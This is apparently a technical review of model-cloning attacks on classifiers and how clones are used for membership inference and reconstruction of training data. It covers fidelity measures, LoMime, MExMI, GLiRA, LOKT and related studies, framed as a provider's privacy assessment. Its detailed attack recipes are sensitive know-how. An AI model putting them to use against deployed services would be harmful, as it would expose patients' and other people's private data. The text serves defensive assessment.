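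In the same 2023 study, Liang and colleagues examined whether commercial services had become harder to clone over the previous four years. They trained clones on each year's answers, which another team had recorded from the services between 2020 and 2022. The recordings contained only the top class and its score, so Liang and colleagues divided the remaining probability equally among the other classes.

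Fidelity against Microsoft's emotion service rose by 5.9 points from 2020 to 2021 on one data set, but by only 1.1 and 0.4 points on two others. The service's accuracy on the first data set had also risen by 3 points, which suggests Microsoft had updated the model. Fidelity against Amazon's sentiment service fell by 2.4 points and then by 0.2. Liang and colleagues saw no clear trend and no sign that the companies had added defences. Changes this small, measured with partly invented probabilities, couldn't support a stronger conclusion. Fidelity differed much more between companies. On one set of faces, it was 64% for Amazon and 84% for Microsoft.

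Microsoft has since withdrawn its emotion service. The two 2026 benchmarks compare attack methods on other kinds of model and don't extend this history.

### Explanations as an extra output

If the service returns explanations, the assessor has to decide whether to train the clone on them. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on extraction, and found that the danger depends on the kind of explanation.

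Gradients reveal the most about the original model, and a single one is enough to recover all the weights of a linear model. In one experiment on handwritten digits, a clone needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 label queries. Counterfactuals also help an attacker because they are close to the point where the original changes its answer. One attack on a census-income model reached about 93% fidelity with 1,000 queries, and another recovered decision trees exactly.

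The evidence on feature-importance scores, which rate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, is harder to read. Many studies add explanations and change the query strategy at the same time. Oksuz and colleagues argue for holding everything else fixed and measuring

$$\Delta = M(\text{answers and explanations}) - M(\text{answers alone}),$$

where $M$ is the attack's success with the same budget and background knowledge.

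*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison for Autolycus, an earlier attack by Oksuz and colleagues that uses two explanation tools, SHAP and LIME, to decide which features to change in the next query. Across 30 combinations of data set and model type, following the SHAP ranking instead of choosing features at random changed fidelity by an average of −0.2 points, and following the LIME ranking changed it by −0.6. Neither change differed reliably from zero.

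LIME also divides each continuous feature into bins and returns the edges of the bin that a record falls in. Using those edges to place queries raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41. But by default the edges are quartiles of the explainer's background data, so they contain no information about the model. Attackers who computed quartiles from their own data did equally well. The service's edges were clearly better, by about 5 points, only when the attacker's data lacked most of the classes.

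Magara and colleagues then built an attack, also called Cutpurse, that uses no explanations. On data with continuous features, its fidelity was 16.3 points higher than Autolycus's when Autolycus lacked the bin edges, and 7.0 points higher when Autolycus had them. Withholding the edges would therefore protect very little. The edges hardly matter for hospital records anyway, because diagnoses and procedures are categories with no natural order. The study covers only default LIME and SHAP settings on tabular data, so a provider that returns gradients or counterfactuals should still include them in the test.

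### Label agreement and probability distance

Fidelity always refers to some set of inputs. For an original $f$, a clone $\hat f$ and inputs drawn from a distribution $D$,

$$F_D = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\arg\max_i f_i(x) = \arg\max_i \hat f_i(x)\right].$$

Tramèr and colleagues measured it on held-out records and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole range of possible feature values. These are their results for models trained on census data with five classes:

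| Original | Unknown parameters | Queries | Agreement on held-out records | Agreement on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiclass logistic regression | 530 | 265 | 99.96% | 99.75% |
| Multiclass logistic regression | 530 | 530 | 100% | 100% |
| Small neural network | 2,225 | 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| Small neural network | 2,225 | 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |

At the smaller budget, the network's clone disagreed with the original about three times as often on random inputs. Random inputs reach parts of a model that ordinary records rarely reach, such as an unused branch of a decision tree, so they are a good way to check whether the whole model has been copied. However, most of them would describe impossible patients, which makes them less relevant to membership attacks on real patients.

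Some original models give different answers to the same input, which limits how closely a clone can match them. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) studies such a model and plots how often the clone agrees with the original beside how often the original agrees with itself when given the same input again. Without the second rate, noise in the original could be mistaken for a failure of the clone.

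To check confidence as well as labels, the assessor can compare the probabilities themselves. Two common measures are the total variation distance and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|f_i(x)-\hat f_i(x)\right|, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \sum_i f_i(x)\ln\frac{f_i(x)}{\hat f_i(x)}.$$

Both are zero when the probabilities match. KL grows especially fast when the clone's probability for a class approaches zero but the original's does not. Suppose the hospital's model chooses between two procedures and gives a patient's actual one a probability of 0.99, while the clone gives it 0.60. The labels agree, so this patient counts towards fidelity. But TV is 0.39, KL is 0.46, and the loss is 0.51 on the clone compared with 0.01 on the original, which could easily hide the patient's membership. The assessor can compute these distances because they have both models,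 even when the imagined attacker sees only labels.

### Unusual records

A clone can have high average fidelity and still fail on the patients who matter most. If 100 of 10,000 patients have rare combinations of diagnoses, a clone could disagree with the original about all of them and still have 99% fidelity. Membership often shows most clearly for these patients, and the clone has little to learn from because the attacker tends to have few queries similar to their records.

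Liang and colleagues found that a clone's fidelity can drop sharply on data unlike the queries used to build it. They cloned Amazon's emotion service using photographs of people told to exaggerate their expressions. The clone agreed with the service on 78% of similar photographs but only 34% of a more natural set.

Even on familiar data, high average fidelity leaves the clone's label uncertain for many individual inputs. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, cloned a chest X-ray classifier with about 96% fidelity. They made sets of 5,000 slightly different versions of the clone by randomly switching off a few of its units, and fidelity stayed about the same. No version disagreed with the base clone on more than 4.4% of images. Yet for between 30% and 74% of images, depending on how many units they switched off, at least one version gave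 a different label.

The upper figure is less alarming than it sounds, because an image counts even if only one version in 5,000 gives a different answer. Baltz and colleagues also didn't test membership. Still, the result is a good reason to train several clones and compare their answers record by record.

Unlike an outside attacker, the provider has the training records, so it can leave them out of the cloning queries and then measure the distance between clone and original on them directly. It can do this separately for the patients whom a membership test on the original exposes most and for the rest. If the distance is large for the most exposed patients, a failed membership attack on this clone is poor evidence that a better clone would be safe.

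## Testing for membership on the clone

Once an assessor has a clone, they can run any membership attack on it, including attacks that need probabilities or gradients. This is most useful when the original returns only labels, because attacking it directly then takes many queries per record.

### Distance to the decision boundary

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each label. The decision boundary is where one region meets another. Training tends to leave more room around the training records than around other records, so members usually sit farther from the boundary. The boundary-distance test measures the smallest change $\delta$ to a record $x$ that makes the model $f$ stop returning the true label $y$:

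$$d(x, y) = \min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_i f_i(x+\delta) \neq y.$$

The tester guesses "member" if $d(x,y)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If the model already mislabels the record, the distance is zero.

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, use two-class logistic regression to explain why distance can replace confidence. If such a model has weights $w$ and gives the true label a probability $p$, then

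$$d = \frac{1}{\lVert w \rVert_2} \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A patient whose procedure gets a probability of 0.99 is therefore about eleven times as far from the boundary as one whose procedure gets 0.60. Anyone who can measure this distance can recover the hidden confidence, up to a constant. Deep networks have no such formula, but they behave roughly like linear models near a given record, and the experiments suggest that the relationship largely holds.

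Measuring the distance to the decision boundary with labels alone takes many queries. HopSkipJump, a standard search method, starts from an input that the model labels differently and uses label checks to move along the boundary towards the record. On a CIFAR-10 model, the attack needed about 2,500 queries per record to match one with access to the model's gradients. A cruder method adds random noise to the record many times and counts how often the label stays the same. For records made of yes-or-no features, such as hospital stays, the noise flips each feature with a small probability.

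Choquette-Choo and colleagues ran the noise test with 10,000 queries per record on four data sets from Shokri and colleagues' work. Half of the tested records were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training data | Correct label means "member" (one query) | Attack using probabilities | Noise test using labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
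| Shopping histories | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Census income | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

The first column of results is for the gap attack, which guesses "member" whenever the model labels the record correctly. Its accuracy follows directly from the model's own accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{train}} - \text{acc}_{\text{test}}}{2}.$$

An expensive attack should beat this one-query rule by a clear margin. On the census data, 10,000 queries per record gained nothing.

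The distance search can also stop before it finds the nearest boundary. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that this happens for more than half of records with the usual HopSkipJump search. Its improved attack first searches towards every other class, then continues with the closest. It also compares each record's distance with those of neighbouring points, and it finds more members at low false positive rates on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

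On a clone, such a thorough search takes only computing time, and the tester can follow the clone's gradients to the decision boundary instead of locating it through predicted labels. But the clone never trained on the original's members, so they may no longer lie farther from the boundary than non-members do.

### Transferring a threshold and transferring the leak

Later papers, including LoMime, cite two label-only studies from 2020 as the source of the "transfer attack", but the two studies transfer different things. Choquette-Choo and colleagues train a separate source model on similar data with its own labels. They choose a distance threshold on that model, whose training records they know, and apply it to distances measured on the original model. They transfer only the threshold, and testing each record still takes thousands of queries.

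Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, attack a clone. Their attacker has data from the same distribution as the original model's training set, sends it to the original for labels, and trains a clone on the results. To test a record, the attacker computes the clone's loss on it using the record's true label, and guesses "member" if the loss is low, without ever querying the original about that record.

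Their most favourable example is a CIFAR-10 model on which the clone attack reached an AUC of 0.94. The gap attack reached 0.815 on the same model. That implies a gap of 63 points between training and test accuracy, and few providers would sell a model that overfitted so badly.

Results for two other models show how much of the signal the clone can lose. All the figures are AUCs.

| Original | Gap attack | Loss on the clone | Boundary distance on the original |
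|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 model | 0.705 | 0.750 | 0.875 |
| Face model | 0.665 | 0.666 | 0.862 |

On the face model, attacking the clone worked no better than asking the original for one label per record. The attacks use different scores, so the table doesn't isolate the loss due to cloning, but the difference is large. Li and Zhang attribute the weaker results on faces and CIFAR-100 to having less cloning data relative to the size of the data set. In a separate CIFAR-100 test with an original trained on 7,000 images, they varied the number of queries from 5,000 to 42,000. More queries improved the attacks, while the clone's size and design mattered less.

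They also checked the distances directly, using a certified radius, a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. Members had a larger average radius than non-members in all six CIFAR-10 originals and in five of the six clones. In the sixth clone, non-members had the larger average radius (0.146, against 0.142 for members). A two-dimensional plot of another clone also showed members and non-members much closer together than in its original.

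The loss probably worked better on clones than the highest probability or the entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) because it takes the true label into account. If the clone confidently gives a non-member the wrong label, the highest probability suggests membership, while the loss suggests non-membership.

The attacker also needs a threshold. Li and Zhang propose treating some of the cloning data as non-members and setting the threshold from their losses. This makes sense only for records left out of the clone's training, since the clone would have unusually low losses on the others. For attackers with no data, they suggest generating random inputs, measuring each one's distance from the decision boundary, and using a percentile of those distances as the threshold. In a test with 100 random images per model, any percentile between the 30th and 80th worked about equally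 well.

### LoMime

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *LoMime*, apply the boundary-distance test to a clone built under tighter restrictions. Their attacker sees only predicted labels and knows the type of model, the number of features and classes, and the range of values each feature can take. The attacker doesn't know the original's architecture, its parameters or any of its training records.

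The attacker still needs some data to start with: 150 records for Location and 1,000 each for Purchase (shopping histories) and Texas (hospital stays), each about a tenth the size of the original model's training set. The original model labels these records, and the attacker trains a first clone on them. In each later round, the attacker makes four copies of every starting record and flips features at random, with a probability ranging from 0.5% for Texas, whose records have 6,170 features, to 10% for Location.

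The attacker then uses the selection rule from Marich to decide which altered records to send. The rule's first step picks the records about which the clone is least certain, and only a quarter of those reach the original model. The attacker adds the new labels to the clone's training data, retrains the clone and repeats this until the budget runs out.

For the membership test, the attacker generates random inputs, measures their distances to the clone's boundary, and sets $\tau$ to the largest distance. The paper's printed rule then classifies a record as a member if its distance is *at most* $\tau$, contrary to the usual argument. This rule would classify every random input as a member, although the random inputs serve as examples of non-members. The threshold makes sense if the rule is reversed, so that a member must lie farther from the boundary than any random input. The printed inequality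 is therefore probably an error, and the experiments, which used a standard software library, probably followed the usual rule.

These are the results for each query budget. The rows marked "original" give the same attack run directly on the original.

| Data set | Queries | Fidelity | Attack accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1,000 | 47.4% | 59.7% | 0.590 |
| Location | 10,000 | 76.9% | 78.3% | 0.836 |
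| Location | 100,000 | 91.3% | 88.3% | 0.896 |
| Location | original | – | 88.7% | 0.892 |
| Purchase | 10,000 | 59.2% | 56.3% | 0.566 |
| Purchase | 100,000 | 72.7% | 68.0% | 0.715 |
| Purchase | 1,000,000 | 96.2% | 85.0% | 0.865 |
| Purchase | original | – | 84.9% | 0.873 |
| Texas | 10,000 | 54.8% | 52.9% | 0.521 |
| Texas | 100,000 | 78.0% | 70.9% | 0.716 |
| Texas | 1,000,000 | 88.6% | 76.6% | 0.811 |
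| Texas | original | – | 81.0% | 0.842 |

The best clones of the Location and Purchase models leaked nearly as much as the originals under this test. In the paper's results table, the Purchase clone built with a million queries had an accuracy of 0.850 and an AUC of 0.865, while the clone built with 100,000 queries had an AUC of 0.715. The paper's discussion attributes the million-query figures to the 100,000-query clone, so its conclusion that an attacker can recover most of the leak with far fewer than a million queries doesn't hold for Purchase.

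Oksuz and colleagues deliberately overfitted the original models, which had almost perfect accuracy on their training records but only 51% to 65% on new ones. With such a wide gap, the gap attack would be right about 70% of the time on Location, 67% on Purchase and 74% on Texas, using one query per record. Membership tests on clones built with 100,000 queries were right 68% of the time on Purchase, barely better than the gap attack, and 71% on Texas, which was worse. Tests on the Texas clone built with a million queries beat the gap attack by only about two points.

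However, the gap attack wrongly classifies as a member every non-member whom the model labels correctly, which is more than half of them for these originals, and it has no threshold to tighten. Distances on a clone give a ranking, so the attacker can keep only the records farthest from the boundary. The paper plots curves of the trade-off between true and false positives but gives no true positive rates at particular low false positive rates. On Texas, the clone's curve stayed below the original's at low false positive rates even after a million queries. The distance test also applies one threshold to every patient, however easy or hard their record is to predict, which is a known weakness at low false positive rates.

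Oksuz and colleagues checked privately that repeated runs varied little, but they report only single runs, so the Location clone's slight lead over its original (0.896 against 0.892) shouldn't be treated as meaningful. For a provider, the larger uncertainty is how the attack would perform on a model that generalises well. These experiments suggest that a clone can reproduce a large leak, but they provide little evidence about small ones.

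### When a clone saves queries

If a clone costs $Q$ queries to build and a direct attack costs $q$ queries per record, the clone is cheaper once the attacker wants to test more than

$$N = \frac{Q}{q}$$

records. Oksuz and colleagues use the 10,000-query noise test as their comparison. At that price, a million-query clone breaks even at 100 records, which is 1% of the 10,000 records in the Purchase and Texas training sets. The 100,000-query Location clone breaks even at ten.

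The answer depends heavily on $q$, and 10,000 is near the top of the range. For a million-query clone, other direct attacks give very different break-even points:

| Direct attack using labels | Queries per record | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Noise test on tabular data | 10,000 | 100 records |
| Full boundary search on photographs | 2,500 | 400 records |
| Short boundary search on photographs | 131 | about 7,600 records |
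| Gap attack | 1 | 1,000,000 records |

The third row comes from Li and Zhang, who stopped the boundary search after 131 queries and still reached AUCs of 0.82 on one CIFAR-10 model and 0.93 on one CIFAR-100 model. Longer searches improved the results up to about 2,500 queries. The models were heavily overfitted, and nobody has shown that such a short search would work on hospital records.

*OSLO* (2024) goes further, with a label-only attack that needs one query per record. The attacker first trains surrogate models on data from the same distribution as the original model's training data. This requires more data than LoMime's attack, but an attacker who has that data would seldom save queries by building a clone that takes a million queries.

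Comparing the attacks by query count also assumes that they work equally well. That is reasonable on Purchase, where the million-query clone matched the original to within a tenth of a point of accuracy. On Texas, the same number of queries produced an attack that was 4.4 points less accurate. A clone built with fewer queries breaks even sooner but leaks less. The 100,000-query Texas clone would break even with the noise test at ten records, but with an accuracy of 71%, compared with the 80% that Choquette-Choo and colleagues obtained by querying a Texas model directly.

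Price is unlikely to determine whether an attacker clones the model. Choquette-Choo and colleagues quoted a price of about $0.10 per 1,000 queries from one commercial service. At that rate, a million queries would cost $100, and a 10,000-query test of one patient would cost $1. Limits on the number of queries, and the risk that the provider notices them, probably matter more. Cloning the hospital's model might make sense for someone with a list of several thousand names, but someone curious about one neighbour has little reason to do it.

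### Cloning and membership inference in a loop

LoMime's attacker finishes the clone before testing for membership. *MExMI* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2022) alternates the two steps, using guesses about membership to improve the clone and the improved clone to make better guesses.

The attacker has a large pool of unlabelled data that may include some of the original model's training records. The hypothesis is that these records make especially good queries. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, a clone's fidelity was 90.3% when the pool contained none of the original's 25,000 training images, 91.3% when half the pool came from them, and 92.3% when the whole pool did.

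In each round of the attack, the attacker queries the original model for labels on a batch of records from the pool. A membership model then predicts which of these records were probably in the original's training set, and the attacker gives those records five times the weight of the others when training the clone. Next, the attacker runs the membership model on the clone's answers for the rest of the pool and discards the records that look like non-members, which requires no queries to the original. After the last round, the attacker uses all the records predicted to be members for a final stage of training that doesn't need the original's labels.

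At first, the membership model is hard to train because the attacker has few labelled records for building shadow models and can't compare those models with the original. Xiao and colleagues assume that the original fits its training data well, so they prefer shadow models with a low training loss, with a small adjustment in favour of larger training sets. Shadow models that scored higher on this measure led to more accurate membership attacks. The best ones, trained on only 2,000 records, did almost as well as a shadow model trained on the original's training data.

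In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker sent 16,000 queries in eight rounds. The clone's fidelity reached 94.07%, compared with 82.93% for ActiveThief, which selects queries without using membership inference. The membership attack reached a precision of up to 84.13%. An attack from Salem and colleagues' *ML-Leaks*, which queried the original model about all 150,000 images in the pool, reached 75.25%. When the interface returned only the top class and its score, fidelity fell to 91.00%, which was 11.5 points above ActiveThief under the same restriction.

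The pool made this task much easier than a real attack would be. It mixed all 50,000 of the original's training images, which came from CIFAR-10, with 100,000 images from ImageNet. A model could therefore score well by learning to tell the two datasets apart, without detecting whether the original had trained on an image. The precision would be more convincing if the non-members had been CIFAR-10 images that the original hadn't trained on.

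Xiao and colleagues also varied the number of training images in the pool while keeping its size at 150,000.

| Training images in the pool | Fidelity of ActiveThief | Fidelity of MExMI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.30% | 79.11% |
| 37,500 | 81.07% | 92.91% |
| 50,000 | 82.93% | 94.07% |

When the pool contained no training images, the gain over ActiveThief shrank from 11 points to under 3, and more than half of the remaining gain came from the final training stage. On its own, discarding apparent non-members lowered fidelity to 74.23%. The paper doesn't evaluate membership inference on this pool. Since the pool had no members, every record the attack flagged would have been a false positive, and the attacker would have had no way to tell from the procedure.

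In their last experiment, Xiao and colleagues used ModelArts, Huawei's machine-learning service, to train a model to read house numbers. The service didn't reveal the model's architecture. They built a clone with 90.32% fidelity using 7,000 queries. The membership attack on the clone had a precision of 87.78% and a recall of 91.77%, almost the same as a direct attack that used about ten times as many queries (87.83% and 92.38%). The experiment shows that the method works through a commercial interface on a model of unknown design, although the attackers chose both the training data and the pool themselves.

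The loop is relevant to a provider whose training data came from a larger collection that others can obtain. For example, the full file of Texas hospital records is public, so an attacker could download it and try to work out which records Shokri and colleagues used for training. If a hospital trained on records that never left its own systems, the row for a pool without training data fits its case better.

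### Clones as a reference for the original

Clones can also help an attacker who is willing to query the original about each record. *GLiRA* (Galichin, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) builds on the offline version of LiRA, which uses only shadow models trained without the tested record. Ordinary shadow models may differ from the original for reasons unrelated to membership, such as a different architecture. GLiRA reduces those differences by distilling each shadow model from the original, so each one is a clone.

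The attacker trains 128 of these clones on random samples of data that the original didn't train on. The attacker fits a bell curve to the clones' confidence scores for a record to estimate how the original would score the record if it hadn't trained on it. The attacker then queries the original with ten slightly altered versions of the record and checks where its scores fall on that curve.

Galichin and colleagues tried two ways of matching a clone to the original. One minimises the KL divergence between their probabilities. The other minimises the squared distance between their logits, which an attacker can estimate from probabilities. If the $K$ logits sum to roughly zero, as they did in the networks tested, then

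$$z_k \approx \ln p_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \ln p_j.$$

Estimated logits worked about as well as real ones, so returning full probabilities instead of logits does little to protect against this attack. The attack worked best when the clones were trained only on the original model's outputs, without the true labels.

The next table gives the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The original was always a ResNet-34 network. For the rows marked "different", the attacker didn't know this and used a VGG16 network.

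| Attack | Attacker's architecture | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline LiRA | same | 2.3% | 9.1% | 3.2% |
| GLiRA, logits | same | 6.1% | 17.6% | 5.0% |
| Offline LiRA | different | 3.2% | 6.6% | 3.9% |
| GLiRA, logits | different | 4.7% | 14.7% | 4.9% |

GLiRA found more members in every column. It is less clear that distillation makes up for not knowing the original's architecture, because ordinary LiRA did better on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 when the attacker used the wrong architecture. GLiRA did worse when the clones were trained on images from a different source than the original's, as an outside attacker's clones usually would be.

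The attack by Li and Zhang depends on the clone inheriting the original's unusual treatment of its members. GLiRA instead infers membership from the difference between the original's confidence and the clones', which would disappear if the clones reproduced the original perfectly. Both attacks can succeed because a real clone inherits only part of the signal. A strong GLiRA result is therefore evidence of a leak in the original, but it doesn't measure how much a stolen copy would reveal.

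Du and colleagues retested GLiRA in 2025 for their paper on imitative attacks and found a much smaller benefit. They attacked ResNet-50 networks, and the attacker had to train all the models before learning which records to test. The percentages are again the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GPU hours for CIFAR-10 |
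|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline LiRA | 0.34% | 1.00% | 0.94% | 2.71% | 142 |
| GLiRA | 0.36% | 0.92% | 0.90% | 3.88% | 73 |
| Proxy attack | 0.77% | 3.51% | 1.84% | 5.01% | 143 |
| Imitative attack | 1.86% | 5.08% | 3.42% | 7.32% | 7 |

In the retest, GLiRA clearly beat LiRA only on CIFAR-100. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, it found fewer members than LiRA on all four data sets. The retest suggests that the original results depend on the set-up, but it doesn't refute them, because the two studies used different networks and data splits.

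Du and colleagues argue that plain distillation gives the attacker only half of what a likelihood-ratio test needs. A clone that has never trained on a record can show how a model like the original treats that record as a non-member, but not how it would treat it as a member. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) had earlier introduced the proxy attack, which estimates the missing member behaviour from how shadow models treat similar records in their own training data.

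The imitative attack applies the same idea to clones. It first trains a clone to match the original's outputs, giving extra weight to the true class and the most likely wrong class. With 100 classes, each of these two counts eleven times as much as any other class. The attacker then selects, from their own data, the 100 records in each class on which the original has the lowest loss, and trains the clone a little longer on those records and their true labels. The clone now treats them as members. For a tested record, the attacker compares the original's confidence score $s$ with two averages:

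$$\Lambda = (s - \bar{s}_{\text{out}})^2 - (s - \bar{s}_{\text{in}})^2.$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{out}}$ is the average score the clones gave the record before the extra training, and $\bar{s}_{\text{in}}$ is their average score afterwards on the selected records of the same class. A high $\Lambda$ means the original's score is closer to the member average. Ten clones are enough, partly because the formula doesn't require estimating the width of a bell curve for each record.

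All the attacks in these two tables query the original about the tested record, so their figures measure how much the original leaks. To measure how much a clone leaks with one of these attacks, an assessor would have to take the final score from the clone instead and recalibrate the averages to match, as Jagielski and colleagues did for LiRA on distilled students.

A provider who tests their own model also has an advantage over the attacker in the last table. The provider knows which records to test before training any models, so they can train reference models with and without those records. On CIFAR-100, this raised the share of members found from 7.3% to 19.8% for the imitative attack and from 2.7% to 18.0% for LiRA.

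## Reconstructing training data from the clone

Model inversion tries to reconstruct training data, unlike membership tests, which need a record to start from. An attacker with a clone can run the whole search for that data on the clone, using its gradients, without querying the original model again.

### Faces from a cloned model

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues tried to reconstruct training data from a clone, using the AT&T face data, a set of photographs of 40 people. The original model was a multiclass logistic regression with one class per person. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart had already inverted this model through queries alone, using about 20,600 queries for each recognisable face. Tramèr and colleagues instead used 41,216 queries to build a clone, then ran the white-box version of the same inversion on it for each person.

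| | Direct inversion | Cloning first |
|---|---|---|
| Queries for one face | 20,600 | 41,216 |
| Queries for 40 faces | about 800,000 | 41,216 |
| Time for one face | 24 minutes | about 11 hours |
| Time for 40 faces | 16 hours | about 11 hours |

The times assume 70 milliseconds per query. Computing the clone's weights took ten of the eleven hours, and would take far less time on current hardware. On these figures, cloning saves the attacker queries beyond two faces and time beyond about 27. The clone's probabilities were within about a thousandth of the original's, and the faces reconstructed from it were visually indistinguishable from those obtained with the original's parameters.

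The paper gives 41,216 as both the number of equations and the number of queries, but each query returned 40 probabilities and so supplied 40 equations. If 41,216 is the number of equations, the attack needed only about 1,030 queries, and the saving was much larger than the twentyfold saving the paper reports. The reported saving and the time estimates are both based on 41,216 queries.

The model was an easy target because it had a single layer, the attackers knew its design, and each class contained only one person's photographs. It had 10,304 weights per person, one for each pixel, so a model covering more people would have taken more work to clone.

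### Models that contain their training records

In the same paper, Tramèr and colleagues cloned a less common type of model, kernel logistic regression, which leaks much more directly. It scores class $i$ by comparing the input $x$ with stored examples:

$$\sum_{r=1}^{s} \alpha_{i,r}\, K(x, x_r) + \beta_i.$$

Here $K$ measures similarity, and the stored examples $x_1, \dots, x_s$, called representers, are records from the training set. They are part of the model's parameters, so an attacker who solves for the parameters also recovers the records.

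The experiment used 64-pixel images of handwritten digits. The original model stored 20 of them, so the attackers had 1,490 unknowns: 1,280 pixel values, 200 weights and 10 offsets. They started from random images and adjusted all the unknowns until the clone's probabilities matched the original's on 50,000 equations. The paper shows five recovered images that clearly resemble the training digits they match. It doesn't report how many of the other fifteen were recovered equally well.

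The attackers had to know how many examples the model stored, but guessing too high would do no harm because the extra examples could get zero weight. Guessing too low changed the result. When the attackers gave their clone of the second model room for only ten images, though the model stored all 1,257 training images, the clone's images came out close to the average digit of each class. The same attack can therefore recover individual training examples or class averages, depending on how many examples the clone can store.

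No cloud service offered kernel logistic regression in 2016, so the result was mostly a warning about models that store training data. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) extends the idea, reconstructing CIFAR-10 photographs from several types of kernel model using only queries.

### Searching among generated images

Deep networks don't store their training images in this way, and a plain search works poorly on them. Most attackers therefore search among the images of a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has a generator, which turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. Training them against each other makes the generator's images realistic. The attacker trains the GAN on public faces and then looks for

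$$\max_z \; \log P(y \mid G(z)),$$

where $G(z)$ is the generated image and $P$ is the probability that the model gives to person $y$.

Aïvodji, Gambs and Ther (2019), in *GAMIN*, tried to reconstruct training data without public images or knowledge of the original model's design. Their attack trains a clone and a generator together. In each round, the attacker sends 64 generated images and 64 images of pure noise to the original model and uses its answers to update the clone. The attacker then adjusts the generator so that the clone assigns its images to the chosen class. Finally, the attacker generates about 1,000 images, filters out noise and combines them into one image.

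Thirteen volunteers tried to name the handwritten digits that the attack produced. They were right 55% of the time when the original model was a simple softmax regression, but only 21% when it was the most complex convolutional network. Each digit took about 320,000 queries on average. The results varied widely between digits. On one network, every volunteer recognised the 3 but only 15% recognised the 1, although the clones' fidelity scores were almost the same (0.74 and 0.75).

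Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that a faithful clone is necessary for inversion but not sufficient. Their evidence that it is necessary is weaker than their evidence that it is not sufficient, which is strong. They measured fidelity by how close the probabilities were on random noise, which reveals little about how the clone behaves on digits.

The attack also worked on an original model trained with differential privacy ($\varepsilon = 2.9$). This is not very surprising, because differential privacy limits the influence of any one record, while the average of a class depends on all of its records.

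The attacker in *Targeted Model Inversion* (Jeong, Chung and colleagues, 2024) has the probabilities that the original returned for somebody's photograph and wants to recover the photograph. The attacker generates 100,000 faces with StyleGAN, a face generator that anyone can download, and queries the original about each one. The attacker then uses the answers to train two networks. One is a clone, made by replacing the last layer of StyleGAN's discriminator. The other converts the original's probabilities into a starting point for the generator. From that starting point, the attacker uses the clone's gradients to refine the face, with no further queries.

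On a model that recognised 530 people, a separate classifier assigned 34% of the reconstructions to the right person. The best competing query-based attack reached 26%, and white-box attacks on the original model reached about 80%. Starting the clone from the discriminator helped, as a clone trained from scratch captured only coarse features and often lost the person's identity.

The targets, however, were test photographs that the original had never trained on. The attack recovers what a user sent to the model, so its success is no evidence that training photographs leak. On a chest X-ray model that classified diseases, the reconstructions revealed the patient's sex, and their age to within about eight years on average. If a hospital used such a model, the attack would threaten the patients whose scans it submits, not the patients in the training set.

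### LOKT: inversion from labels alone

*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) limits the attacker to the target model's predicted labels. In its attack, LOKT, the generator and the first clone are each used to train the other.

1. The generator receives a person's class number and some random numbers, and proposes a face.
2. The original labels the face. Early in training, its label rarely matches the requested person.
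3. A discriminator with a classifier attached learns to tell generated faces from public photographs and to predict the original's label. This classifier is the first clone.
4. The generator adjusts its faces so that they look real and the first clone assigns them to the requested person. Steps 1 to 4 repeat many thousands of times.
5. The attacker generates 500 faces per person, has the original label them, and trains three larger clones on the results.
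6. The attacker runs a white-box inversion on the three clones together, searching among the generator's faces.

In the main experiment, the original model had trained on 30,027 photographs of 1,000 celebrities from the CelebA collection. The attacker had 30,000 other photographs from the same collection and tried to reconstruct the faces of 300 of the celebrities. A separate classifier trained on the private photographs assigned 93.93% of the reconstructions to the right person. The best earlier label-only attack, which searched the original model directly, scored 73.93%. Three complete repetitions gave similar averages, 93.1% and 74.9%.

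LOKT used 12.66 million queries, 30% fewer than the direct search's 17.98 million, but still about 42,000 for each person attacked. *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives $0.001 per call as the low end of commercial prices for face recognition. At that price, LOKT's queries would cost $12,660.

The generator seems to be essential. Inverting a clone trained on public photographs labelled by the original succeeded for only 5.87% of people. LOKT's first clone reached 42.07% with the same network design and inversion method, which was older than the one in the main experiment. Many of the celebrities resembled nobody in the public photographs, so the clone trained on those photographs saw few or no examples of them. Rebalancing the photographs raised that clone's score only to 9.60%. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because LOKT's first clone learned from about 12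 million labelled images and the other from 30,000, so both quantity and variety differed.

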